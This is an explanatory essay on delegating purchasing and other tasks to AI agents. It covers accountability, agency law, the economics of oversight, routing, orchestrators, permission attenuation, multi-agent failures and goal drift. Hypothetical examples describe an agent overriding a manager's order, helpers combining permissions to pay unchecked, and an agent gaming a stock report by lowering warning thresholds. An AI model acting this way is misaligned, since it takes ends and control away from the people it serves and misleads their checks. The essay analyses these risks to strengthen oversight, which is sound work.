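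In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to execute it. In open delegation, the client leaves something for the contractor to work out. The client may name a result and leave the contractor to find the steps, or may leave the contractor to decide when to act. For example, the instruction "If a clinic looks likely to run short, order more gloves" leaves an agent to judge when to order. "If the count drops below 200, order 500" leaves it almost nothing to judge if the count is reliable. But if the stock records are a week old, the agent has to decide how to find the true number, which makes the task open.

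Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that no delegation to an autonomous agent is completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. A closed instruction isn't always safer. People often leave a task open because they lack up-to-date local knowledge. For example, an order to buy from a named supplier is useless if the supplier went bankrupt that morning. But an agent that can solve problems for itself is more likely to do something its client didn't expect.

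Checking the result is a separate action from doing the task. Clients can do the check themselves, give it to the contractor or a third party, or leave it undone. If the agent both orders gloves and records their arrival, the manager depends on it to report its own mistakes. Having a nurse confirm each delivery gives the manager evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after letting one trader, Nick Leeson, effectively control both the trading and the back office that should have checked it (Spinellis, 2026, *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*). He could therefore keep making unauthorised trades and hiding the losses. The inquiry blamed management's failure to understand the work, separate the duties and act on warnings, rather than delegation as such.

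### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count splitting a job into parts and passing them on as delegation only if authority, responsibility and accountability are also transferred. For the purchasing agent, authority is permission to place orders, responsibility is the job of keeping the shelves full, and accountability is having to answer for empty ones. An agent with the responsibility but too little authority can't succeed. For example, it might see that a supplier has stopped delivering but have no permission to use another.

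Accountability is the hardest of these to transfer. Spinellis writes that managers "delegate execution, not accountability". The rule is more exact in the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a manual on how commanders should direct their forces. Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, but the commander remains "solely responsible and accountable" for what they do with it. Delegation therefore makes another person answerable without releasing the one who delegated. Tomašev and colleagues similarly hold that an agent can't escape accountability by blaming a subcontractor.

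Tomašev and colleagues also propose ways to hold an AI agent accountable for its work, such as a deposit that it forfeits if the work fails. But the penalty falls on whoever owns or runs the agent, because the deposit is their money. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", where an organisation includes a human expert mainly to absorb liability for outcomes the expert can't control. A purchasing manager who had to sign 300 orders a day would be in that position.

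An agent's authority should depend on how far people can trust it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast atomic execution, in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, with open-ended delegation, in which it may break down an objective and pursue subgoals. A new agent would start with spending caps and mandatory oversight, and gain freedom as its record improved. They recognise that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. One remedy they suggest is a separate credential for each skill, because a thousand correct orders for gloves are little evidence that an agent can choose a disinfectant.

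Another safeguard from Tomašev and colleagues is to delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective or too costly to verify, the delegator splits the task into smaller parts until each one has a suitable check. This is a good rule for choices of means, but it can't make a choice of ends checkable. The chain could split "choose the best dressing" into a price comparison and a survey of how much each dressing hurts, and check both. Somebody would still have to decide how many euros to spend to spare a patient pain, and no test can verify that answer. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify the values.

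### When an agent should question an order

People who accept someone's authority carry out some instructions without critical thought or moral scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of such instructions. Offices depend on this zone, since a clerk who demanded reasons for every glove order would get little done. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and system instructions determine how wide the zone is in current AI systems, and that a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule.

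This leaves many ordinary mistakes inside the zone. Suppose the manager means to order 400 gloves for a small clinic but types 4,000, which is still within the spending limit. The order is neither dangerous nor forbidden, so an agent that screens only for violations would place it. A storeroom clerk would probably question it. If the agent passed the order to other agents, each might carry out its part just as readily.

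Tomašev and colleagues want designers to build "dynamic cognitive friction" into agents, so that an agent recognises when a permitted request is ambiguous enough, in context, to justify challenging it or asking a person. They also want to slow down human overseers by asking them for a justification when uncertainty is high, but not at every routine step, because people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. The proposal does not settle how to make agents behave this way reliably.

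An agent can also go too far in the other direction, by questioning an order and acting on its own answer. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish kinds of help by how they depart from the request. Suppose the manager asks for 400 latex gloves from a named supplier. The agent could offer:

- Literal help: it orders those gloves.
- Overhelp: it orders them, and also the hand gel that will run out on the same day.
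- Critical help: it gets 400 latex gloves from a different supplier, because the named one delivers late.
- Critical overhelp: it changes the supplier and adds the hand gel.
- Hyper-critical help: it buys 300 nitrile gloves instead, because two nurses at the clinic are allergic to latex.

Falcone and Castelfranchi use the term "collaborative conflicts" for disputes that come from an agent's wish to help rather than from a misunderstanding or a selfish aim. In hyper-critical help, the agent acts on an interest of the client that the client hadn't considered, and doesn't fully deliver what the client requested. An agent can therefore choose goals for the client even when it understands its instructions and means well.

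The agent may be right about the nitrile gloves. It could mention the allergies and wait for an answer, instead of silently obeying or overruling the manager. The chain would then benefit from what the agent knows and still decide what the purchase is for.

### Two human rules for departing from an order

Armies and courts have had to decide how far someone acting for another person may depart from instructions. The Army's approach, mission command, descends from reforms in the Prussian army after its defeat by Napoleon. The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did.

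Under mission command, an order emphasises the result and leaves the method to the subordinate. It includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. The intent sets the limits on a subordinate's initiative. Within those limits, subordinates have a duty to act when their orders no longer fit the situation. They "must depart from their orders" if they can't contact the commander or have little time to seize an opportunity. Commanders keep tighter control when units have to act in close coordination, and they also take legal and ethical ambiguity into account.

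One of the Army's examples is a letter that Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant asked Sherman to break up the opposing army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but wanted to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied six days later, restating the aim and promising not to let side issues distract him from it.

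The clinic chain could easily imitate this exchange by having the agent state its goal and plan each month before it buys anything. If the plan began with "spend as little as possible," the chain could catch the misunderstanding before supplies ran out.

The law of agency covers people ("agents") who act on behalf of others ("principals"), such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US rules, agents have actual authority to take an action if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to take it. This authority includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", according to the rule quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, so a courier who drives a parcel across the country for someone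 may buy petrol on that person's behalf.

Cases near the edge of an agent's authority are more useful for software. In an example from Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a hotel manager may have more stationery printed but may not rename the hotel. In a hypothetical from Open Casebook, an agent with authority to buy rare books signs a contract that also waives the buyer's right to a trial over an unrelated dispute. The agent had no authority to sign that contract. The hypothetical draws on a 2018 case in which a court held that a tax and estate lawyer lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. By the same reasoning, permission to buy gloves shouldn't extend to accepting terms that let the supplier sell the clinics' data.

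The Restatement gives agents a duty to obey lawful instructions, while the Army gives subordinates a duty to depart from them in some situations, but the two rules differ less in practice than this suggests. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) allows disobedience when it is clearly in the principal's interest and there isn't time to ask. Saylor Academy describes a similar rule for emergencies, which lets an agent do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. These rules permit departures, whereas the Army sometimes requires them. When subordinates are unsure whether to call or act, the Army also wants them to act, as long as they can stay within the commander's intent.

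A subordinate must work within the commander's intent, and a person acting for a principal must work within the principal's objectives, so neither has authority to choose the ends. Both rules therefore support treating the choice of ends as the point where delegation changes in kind. But both also depend on someone interpreting what another person wants, and whoever does so can end up choosing the ends without anyone noticing.

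The legal rule is the better default for the purchasing agent. Soldiers may be out of radio contact, but an AI agent can almost always send a message, and most purchases can wait for the reply. Mission command also requires competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, which soldiers build through shared training and experience. Spinellis observes that an AI agent doesn't normally develop this way or keep reliable memories of past work. The chain could still write a narrow exception into the mandate, such as permission to buy one day's supplies from any approved supplier if a clinic would run out before anyone could answer.

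Agency law is only an analogy here, because a machine or computer program can't legally be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). An AI agent has no legal duty to stay within its authority, as a person would, so whoever delegates to it has to rely on limits in the software.

### What the final say is worth

A manager can keep the right to reject an agent's choices and still have little influence over them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a purchasing manager signs whatever the agent proposes, the manager has formal authority but the agent has real authority.

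Their economic model makes it possible to calculate what the final say is worth. A principal and an agent can carry out one project or none. The projects all look alike until someone investigates them, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than guessing. In the clinic chain, the principal is the purchasing manager and the projects are possible replacements for the discontinued disinfectant. The calculation needs four quantities:

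- *E* is the probability that the manager finds out what the options are worth.
- *e* is the probability that the agent does.
- *B* is the value to the chain of the manager's preferred option.
- *αB* is the average value to the chain of the agent's preferred option, where *α* is above 0 and at most 1.

There are four possible cases, depending on who has found out about the options.

| Who knows the options | Probability | Value if the manager has the final say | Value if the agent has the final say |
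|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *E·e* | *B* | *αB* |
| Only the manager | *E·(1−e)* | *B* | *B* |
| Only the agent | *(1−E)·e* | *αB* | *αB* |
| Neither | *(1−E)·(1−e)* | 0 | 0 |

If only the manager knows the options, the agent has nothing better to propose and follows the manager's suggestion. If only the agent knows them, the manager approves its proposal, because *αB* is better than nothing. The final say therefore changes the result only when both know the options. The manager can then replace a choice worth *αB* with one worth *B*, gaining *(1−α)·B*.

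Subtracting the chain's expected value under the agent's final say from its value under the manager's gives the same answer:

*[E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B] − [e·α·B + (1−e)·E·B] = E·e·(1−α)·B*

This assumes that *E* and *e* stay the same whoever has the final say, so the costs of investigating cancel out.

Suppose the manager has a 30% chance of knowing the options and the agent has an 80% chance. Suppose also that the manager's favourite option is worth *B* and the agent's favourite is worth 70% as much. The final say is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 × *B*, or 0.072*B*. If keeping it costs €50 per decision in staff time and delay, it pays only when *B* is above about €694. If the manager spends the €50 only when the agent makes a proposal, the agent's 80% chance drops out of the calculation and the threshold falls to about €556.

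*B* measures benefit, not price. A cheap disinfectant can greatly benefit a clinic, so a rule that sends only orders above €2,000 to the manager may miss decisions worth reviewing.

If *E* is zero, the final say is worth nothing, however large *B* is. A manager who can't tell one disinfectant from another can only approve the proposal or leave the clinics without disinfectant. Choosing a better-informed reviewer helps more. If an infection-control nurse had a 60% chance of knowing the options, the value of the final say would double and the first threshold would fall to about €347.

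Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed principal can still exert some control by withholding approval until the agent provides evidence that rules out a harmful project. For example, the manager might refuse to sign without a laboratory certificate, although this works only if the manager can verify it. Even an ignorant manager could also protect the clinics by rejecting every proposal if the agent's favourite did more harm than good on average.

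### Does the final say discourage software?

In the full model, *E* and *e* depend on who has the final say. The agent, who is a person in Aghion and Tirole's examples, investigates in the hope of getting a private benefit *b* from their preferred project, such as an easier job or better career prospects. If the principal can overrule them, some of that effort is wasted, so they investigate less. A small increase in *e* brings the agent a return of *(1−E)·b* when the principal has the final say and *(1−β·E)·b* when the agent does, where *β* is the share of *b* that the agent still gets, on average, from the principal's preferred project. Because *β* is normally below 1, agents work harder at finding good projects when nobody can overrule them.

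This effect can outweigh the value of keeping the final say. With the earlier numbers, letting the agent decide is worth 0.62*B* to the chain, while keeping the final say is worth 0.692*B* if the agent's chance of knowing the options stays at 80%. But if the prospect of rejection reduced that chance to below about 65%, the chain would do better to let the agent decide, even if reviews were free.

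Checking can discourage people when their job is to discover the right action. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model of this situation with cases where everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, such as embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. By this reasoning, the chain loses no initiative by checking that every supplier is on the approved list, but it might by checking every choice of a new product.

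This worry applies much less to an AI agent, which has no career to advance. Nothing suggests that rejecting one proposal makes the agent search less carefully for the next. The chain can also tell the agent to compare ten suppliers and then check the log, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model effort is the worker's private choice. Their other reason for delegating, that some authority makes a job more attractive to the worker, has no obvious counterpart in software.

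Something similar could still happen through training. If a developer rewarded an agent whenever managers approved its proposals, the agent might learn to suggest familiar products instead of looking for better ones. Its maintainers might also put less work into its search tools if managers usually ignored the results. Neither possibility follows from the model, and a developer could guard against both.

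The agent's choices can differ from the manager's even without a private benefit. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but an incomplete objective can still lead an agent away from what its designers intended, which is enough to put *α* below 1. The manager can't read *α* from the agent's log. If the agent began to favour low spending over full shelves, *α* would fall and the final say would become more valuable, but the manager might have no reason to suspect the change.

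The manager's half of the model needs no adjustment, because the manager is still a person with limited time. When the manager has the final say, the marginal return to *E* is *(1−α·e)·B*. If *α* is 0.7 and *e*, the agent's chance of knowing the options, rises from 50% to 90%, that return falls from 0.65*B* to 0.37*B*. As the agent improves, the manager gains less from studying the options and will probably study them less. Real authority then moves to the agent even though nobody has changed the rules. Aghion and Tirole find the same shift when a principal has too many subordinates to supervise or has to decide quickly.

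They also predict that principals will keep the decisions they know well from experience. For the clinic chain, these include the choice of ends, since the chain knows far more about what it wants from its purchases than about this week's syringe prices. Suppose the manager has a 90% chance of knowing the right answer to a question about ends, the agent still has an 80% chance of knowing the options, and the agent's favourite answer is worth only 30% of *B*. A €50 review then pays once *B* is above about €99. For the choice of syringe supplier, the manager's chance might be 10% and the agent's favourite might be worth 90% of *B*, which raises the threshold to €6,250.

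These figures are invented, but the difference between them shows why a manager might personally approve a small change of aim and leave much larger orders to the agent. The low threshold applies only if the manager can recognise such a change, and an order for 50 boxes of cheap dressings doesn't look like a decision about patients' comfort.

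## Choosing routes, tools and other agents

Routing means choosing the path, tool, model or helper used to do a task. The word covers several acts. A planner chooses a vehicle's route, a dispatcher program chooses which AI model answers a request, and an agent may choose another agent to do part of its work. An agent that chooses a helper can hand over money, data and some of its own discretion along with the job. Routing still looks safe to leave to an agent because it concerns only means. If the clinics get their gloves, the chain may not care which software compared the prices.

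### An AI-planned route on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover completed the first drives on another world along routes planned by AI. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth in real time. Human planners normally send it waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where it receives new instructions. For these drives, Anthropic's generative AI model Claude chose the waypoints, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) by JPL, the NASA laboratory that led the demonstration. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then drew a continuous path.

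Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified over 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes, as Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains. The rover's drivers adjusted Claude's route at one narrow corridor because photographs taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, using its own navigation system to steer around obstacles between waypoints.

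JPL describes the AI as creating the route without input from human route planners. That description fits the first draft better than the final plan, since engineers had given Claude years of driving data and drivers corrected its route. Neither account describes Claude as deciding where the rover should go or what it should study. SAE International classifies a car's route as strategic, but here the route served a goal that people had set.

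Two short drives are weak evidence of how well Claude plans, and both accounts come from organisations that wanted the demonstration to succeed. The drives are more useful as an example of how to review a plan. A rover's route is a complete plan that people can test before it has any effect, and the reviewers had information that the planner lacked. People could check the purchasing agent's monthly plan in the same way. The agent's choice of a helper is harder to review like this, because the agent often chooses in the middle of a job and the choice takes effect at once.

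### How a program chooses a model

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys programs that choose between language models. A router examines each request and sends it to one model from a fixed pool. In a related method called cascading, a small, cheap model answers first, and a larger model takes over if the program estimates that the answer isn't good enough. The program may judge a request by simple features such as its length, or use a classifier trained on how well each model did in the past.

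Some routers also take price into account. One system in the survey predicts each model's chance of answering correctly, combines this with the model's cost, and picks the highest score. A simple score of this kind would be:

*score = p − w·c*

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *c* is the cost in euros, and *w* is the weight given to cost. Suppose the purchasing agent needs a model to read a supplier's terms of sale. A small model has an 80% chance of reading them correctly and costs €0.02, while a large one has a 95% chance and costs €0.20. If *w* is 0.5, the scores are 0.79 and 0.85, so the router picks the large model. If *w* is 1, the scores are 0.78 and 0.75, so it picks the small one.

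The router's choice is tactical, but whoever sets the weight *w* decides how much a misread contract matters. Someone at the clinic chain should therefore set *w*, even if nobody reviews the router's individual choices.

Training can build in a similar trade-off less visibly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained it on measured correctness, on which answers users preferred and on when they switched models. Users may prefer an answer that isn't correct. After the launch in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a backlash that many people blamed on the router. Some users were upset about losing a favourite model, so the complaints weren't only about how the router chose. These users had treated the model as a friend or therapist, and the choice of model was more than a technical detail to them.

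### How an agent directs other agents

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among other agents. *Magentic-One* (2024) gave an early description of one, and *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a version that involves the user more. It works roughly as follows:

1. The orchestrator discusses the task with the user and writes a plan.
2. It chooses an agent for the current step and writes that agent's instructions.
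3. It records progress in a ledger, including whether the step is complete and whether the plan needs to change.
4. It moves to the next step, or writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it.
5. When the work is finished, it writes the final response.

An orchestrator has more influence than a router that only passes a request on, because it writes the instructions for its helper. It can also get those instructions wrong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked an orchestrator running on GPT-5 for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. The orchestrator told its helper to find the release year of a song with the same title. The helper correctly gave the song's year, 2015, but the original question was about the novel.

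As with the wrong beacon near Cali, nobody had changed the purpose of the work. Anyone who checked the helper's answer only against the helper's instructions would have found no mistake, so reviewers also need to see the original request.

### When a routing choice stops being tactical

One possible criterion is that a routing choice is tactical as long as it leaves four things unchanged:

- permissions, meaning what the agents can do together
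- data exposure, meaning who can see the chain's information
- accountability, meaning who answers for the result
- the end that the work serves

A new tool should be compared with what the mandate allows, rather than with what the agent has done before. Otherwise almost any new tool would fail, since even a search on a supplier's website reveals that someone is looking for gloves. If the chain has already approved three price-comparison tools and the data each may receive, switching between them is tactical.

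| The purchasing agent's choice | Permissions | Data exposure | Accountability | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model from the same provider | Same | Same | Same | Same, if the model reads the mandate the same way |
| An outside supplier's agent | Same | The supplier sees what the clinics buy and pay | Partly with another company | The supplier's interests may affect the advice |
| A helper with payment rights | The agents can now pay as well as order | The helper sees the orders | Unclear unless someone owns the helper's actions | Same |

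The cheaper model passes, although a model from a different provider might not, because the clinics' data would go to a new company. The cheaper model could still be a poor choice, because a weaker model may misread contracts. The chain should first test it on old orders where the right handling is already known.

The supplier's agent fails even if it compares prices very well. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may share agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. When the purchasing agent turns to a supplier's agent, one organisation no longer controls the whole chain. The purchasing agent can shut down its own helper and read its logs, but it can't do this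 with the supplier's agent. The supplier's agent may also recommend the supplier's own syringes.

The helper with payment rights is easier to miss. The purchasing agent doesn't gain access to the bank account, and the helper gains no new abilities, but together they can choose a purchase and pay for it without anyone else being involved. Software that checks each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong, so the criterion has to apply to the whole group.

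A choice is strategic only if it changes the goal. The data problem and the payment problem don't make a choice strategic, because the agent may still be trying to keep the shelves full. But they change the terms on which the chain delegated the job, and the chain should decide whether to accept the new terms. Routing is therefore a poor marker for where tactical automation becomes strategic delegation, though some routing choices still need approval.

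### Passing on limited authority

An agent with a task can do it alone, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. Tomašev and colleagues point out that these options differ in expected cost and confidence. Giving each successive agent in a chain less authority than the one before can limit the danger of sub-delegation.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states this as a rule called attenuation. An agent may remove permissions or add conditions when it delegates, but it can't add permissions. If *γ₀* is the chain's original grant and *γ₁*, *γ₂* and so on are the grants that agents pass on, then:

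*γₙ ≤ … ≤ γ₂ ≤ γ₁ ≤ γ₀*

However many agents are involved, the last one can do only what the chain allowed the first one to do. For example, the chain might let the purchasing agent spend up to €40,000 by the end of the month. That agent could let a helper spend up to €5,000 of it on dressings by Friday, and the helper could let another agent spend up to €1,000 of that by noon.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, show how software could enforce such limits. In their example, an owner lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Before each trade, the system checks that this person owns the agent and that the permission exists, is within its time limits and has not been revoked. The permission expires automatically. They also describe a compulsory delay for large transactions, which gives a revocation time to take effect.

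*Overlaying Governance* (2026) also proposes limiting how many times authority can pass from one agent to another and requiring several parties to approve some delegations. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses digital tokens that an agent can restrict further without contacting the issuer, which would be useful when the purchasing agent works overnight.

Attenuation can still fail if software checks each grant separately. Suppose the agent has €5,000 and allows two helpers to spend €3,000 each. Each helper has less authority than the agent, but together they can spend €6,000. The software therefore has to reserve money from a shared balance before either helper spends it. A limit of €2,000 per order has a similar weakness, because twenty such orders would use up the month's budget.

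The rule also can't ensure that the first helper received the right permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose what to include in a grant, while cryptography only stops later agents from expanding it. If the purchasing agent gives a price-comparison helper €5,000 it doesn't need, every later check can still pass. Expiry has limits too, because a permission that ends on Friday won't erase a price list an outside company copied on Thursday.

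A purpose is harder to narrow than a budget. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes recording both in the token, but software can't check whether "comfortable dressings" is a narrower purpose than "dressings at the lowest cost" unless someone has defined those terms for the clinics.

### How teams of agents fail

Limits on authority cap the damage that a group of agents can do, but the group may still do the work badly. Groups of agents often did little better than a single agent on standard tests, which led Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) to study why. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* analysed seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, with help from six experts. It identified 14 kinds of failure, which fall into problems with specifying the task, coordinating the agents and verifying the result.

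Later experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising a group, in 260 configurations that used the same tools and amount of computing. Groups did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that splits into separate parts, and up to 70.0% worse on planning where each step depends on earlier ones. Groups whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work.

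This evidence suggests that the purchasing agent might benefit from helpers when comparing glove prices for twelve clinics, but not when choosing syringes and the needles that have to fit them. The evidence is only a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

Stojanovska and colleagues tested delegation more directly in November 2026. They gave four models questions that each required several separate facts, such as the release years of five books. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web. In the others, an orchestrator with no web access was either allowed or required to delegate the searches. The table shows average accuracy.

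| Set-up | Facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff | Later facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Compulsory delegation did worse than a single agent in 21 of 32 combinations of model, subject and period, and better in 10. The largest loss was for GPT-5 on economic growth in 2025, where accuracy fell from 89% to 35%. One reason was that orchestrators added false details to requests about unfamiliar subjects. The same problem could arise in replacing the discontinued disinfectant, because the best substitute may have come out after the model was trained.

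The helpers also returned only their final answers, so orchestrators often couldn't see that a search had failed. When a website refused access, single agents got 73% of the affected answers right, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation. The tasks were short enough for one agent, so the experiment doesn't rule out benefits on longer jobs that one agent couldn't manage. The smallest of the four models did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight conditions.

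Orchestrators may cause more failures than their helpers. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes 67.7% of failures in four systems to the orchestrator. All four orchestrators ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The figure may exaggerate the orchestrator's share, since part of its job is to handle the helpers' mistakes.

Some failures are much easier to recover from than others. *OrchestraBench* (2026) introduced faults into a series of calculations by a Claude agent. When a tool failed, the agent always recovered by doing the calculation itself. It finished correctly only 30% of the time when its instructions were ambiguous, and never when its context contained misleading material or it acted too early. Retrying didn't help with the last two faults because the cause was still there.

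A mistake may pass through several steps before it becomes visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first symptom. In a common pattern, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. Magentic-One detected trouble in 41% of its failed runs with the help of its ledger, but didn't respond effectively.

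The purchasing agent, for example, might falsely believe that a clinic has 900 gloves when it has 90. A helper that receives this number would sensibly order none, so the manager would have no order to question. Stojanovska and colleagues found that telling helpers to report failed searches brought only limited gains. It may be more dependable to have ordinary software send each helper the original request and the latest stock count, so that the helper doesn't have to rely on the orchestrator's summary.

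## When an agent changes its goal

The purchasing agent can switch suppliers, models and helpers and still do the job the clinic chain gave it. If it changes the goal, even a well-chosen supplier may serve a purpose nobody asked for. But people use "changing the goal" to describe several different acts, some of which are an ordinary part of carrying out a task.

### Four things an agent can do to a goal

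| Act | The purchasing agent's version |
|---|---|
| Choosing a subgoal | To keep the shelves full, it gets all twelve clinics to count their stock on the same day |
| Interpreting a vague goal | It takes "keep the clinics supplied" to mean five days' stock of every product |
| Reweighting goals that conflict | The chain wants full shelves and little waste, and the agent lets stocks fall to two days so that fewer dressings expire |
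| Replacing the goal | It works to keep the stock report free of warnings, and lowers the level at which a warning appears |

Choosing a subgoal is tactical. Interpreting a goal for the first time is also tactical, as long as the agent is trying to work out what the chain wants. Once the chain has accepted that "supplied" means five days' stock, an agent that quietly changes the meaning to two days is revising the goal.

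Reweighting is easy to miss because the agent keeps every goal and could truthfully report that it is still pursuing full shelves and low waste. Replacement may look like diligence because warnings normally show where stocks are low, so an agent that keeps the shelves full will also see few warnings. The difference appears only when the agent can remove a warning without filling the shelf.

### When an agent should drop a goal

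In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque examined when a rational agent should give up something it intends to do. They described an intention as a goal that an agent keeps until it has a reason to stop. In the simplest version, which they called fanatical commitment, the agent keeps the goal until it believes either that it has achieved it or that it never will. In a more flexible version, the goal also depends on a further condition, such as the purpose it serves, and the agent may drop the goal once it believes the condition no longer holds.

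The flexible version describes how an agent should treat a subgoal. If the clinics install scanners that count stock continuously, the agent should drop the shared counting day. If it keeps pressing nurses to count on Mondays, it is treating the counting day as a goal in itself, as it would be if it protected a glove reserve while a clinic ran short.

Cohen and Levesque used the same idea to distinguish what an agent intends from what it only expects. Someone who goes to the dentist may expect pain, but won't look for pain elsewhere if the treatment doesn't hurt. Similarly, an agent that buys cheap dressings may expect them to hurt more without intending that. The chain may still object to the purchase because of this side effect.

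In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff compared three policies for keeping an intention. BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. In the table, the agent intends to get 400 latex gloves to the north clinic.

| Type of agent | When it drops the intention | What the purchasing agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | When it believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying to buy latex gloves after every maker has stopped producing them |
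| Single-minded | When it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | Stops when no latex gloves are left to buy |
| Open-minded | When it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal behind the intention | Also stops if the clinic switches to nitrile gloves |

Open-minded commitment is the most sensible of the three for means, since it lets an agent drop its intention to order 400 gloves that a clinic has stopped using. But the rule only connects intentions to goals and doesn't specify who may change the goals. An agent that abandoned the goal of full shelves on its own would still satisfy it. The chain might therefore want an agent that is open-minded about means and single-minded about ends, and that asks for instructions when an end becomes impossible instead of choosing another.

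Research on goal reasoning goes further by building systems that form new goals while they work. In a 2010 paper on a naval strategy simulation, Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described a four-step cycle in which the system detects that events differ from its predictions, looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue now. If a delivery of syringes did not arrive, the purchasing agent might conclude that the couriers were on strike, form the goal of finding another courier, and put that ahead of comparing glove prices.

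The new goal in this example is only a subgoal, because it still serves the original goal for the shelves. In the naval system, people had also written the rules the system used to turn explanations into goals. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) lists goal management as one of the main aspects of autonomy and reserves the term "full autonomy" for systems in which the machine handles every aspect. For oversight, though, which goals a system may form matters more than whether it forms any.

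### A standard that puts the line at the goal

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that runs without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". By these definitions, an agent that orders gloves for a year without speaking to anyone is automated, and becomes autonomous only if it can change its goal or intended domain of use.

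ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy is close to the distinction between tactical automation and strategic delegation, but doesn't match it exactly. It defines autonomy as an ability, so an agent could qualify without ever using it. Changing the domain of use is also enough, so an agent that started buying for a veterinary practice next door would count even if it still aimed to keep shelves full. An agent that changed its goal under the manager's control would not be autonomous. ISO/IEC calls a system under outside control or oversight "heteronomous".

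Most other definitions take the goal as given. In *Autonomous systems*, the German research institute bidt criticises the ISO/IEC wording for not doing so, and asks how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. It contrasts the wording with a definition from the German body acatech, in which an autonomous system achieves a predetermined goal, and with the ALFUS definition, in which human operators or another system assign the goals. In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016), an autonomous system also pursues a given goal, within a set of rules.

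Others define autonomy by how much people supervise the system. A draft aviation vocabulary from BSI (2024), the British standards body, describes autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites the ISO/IEC definition as an example of this approach, so readers disagree about which half of the definition matters.

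The standard is therefore a precedent for the line, though an unusual one, and because it only defines terms, it doesn't require any supervision. The competing definitions don't count against the line either. If a fully autonomous system pursues an assigned goal without help, an agent that changes the goal goes beyond what even full autonomy allows.

### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. Each agent managed a portfolio, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured profit, but no order to change its goal. Stocks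 that served one goal worked against the other, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

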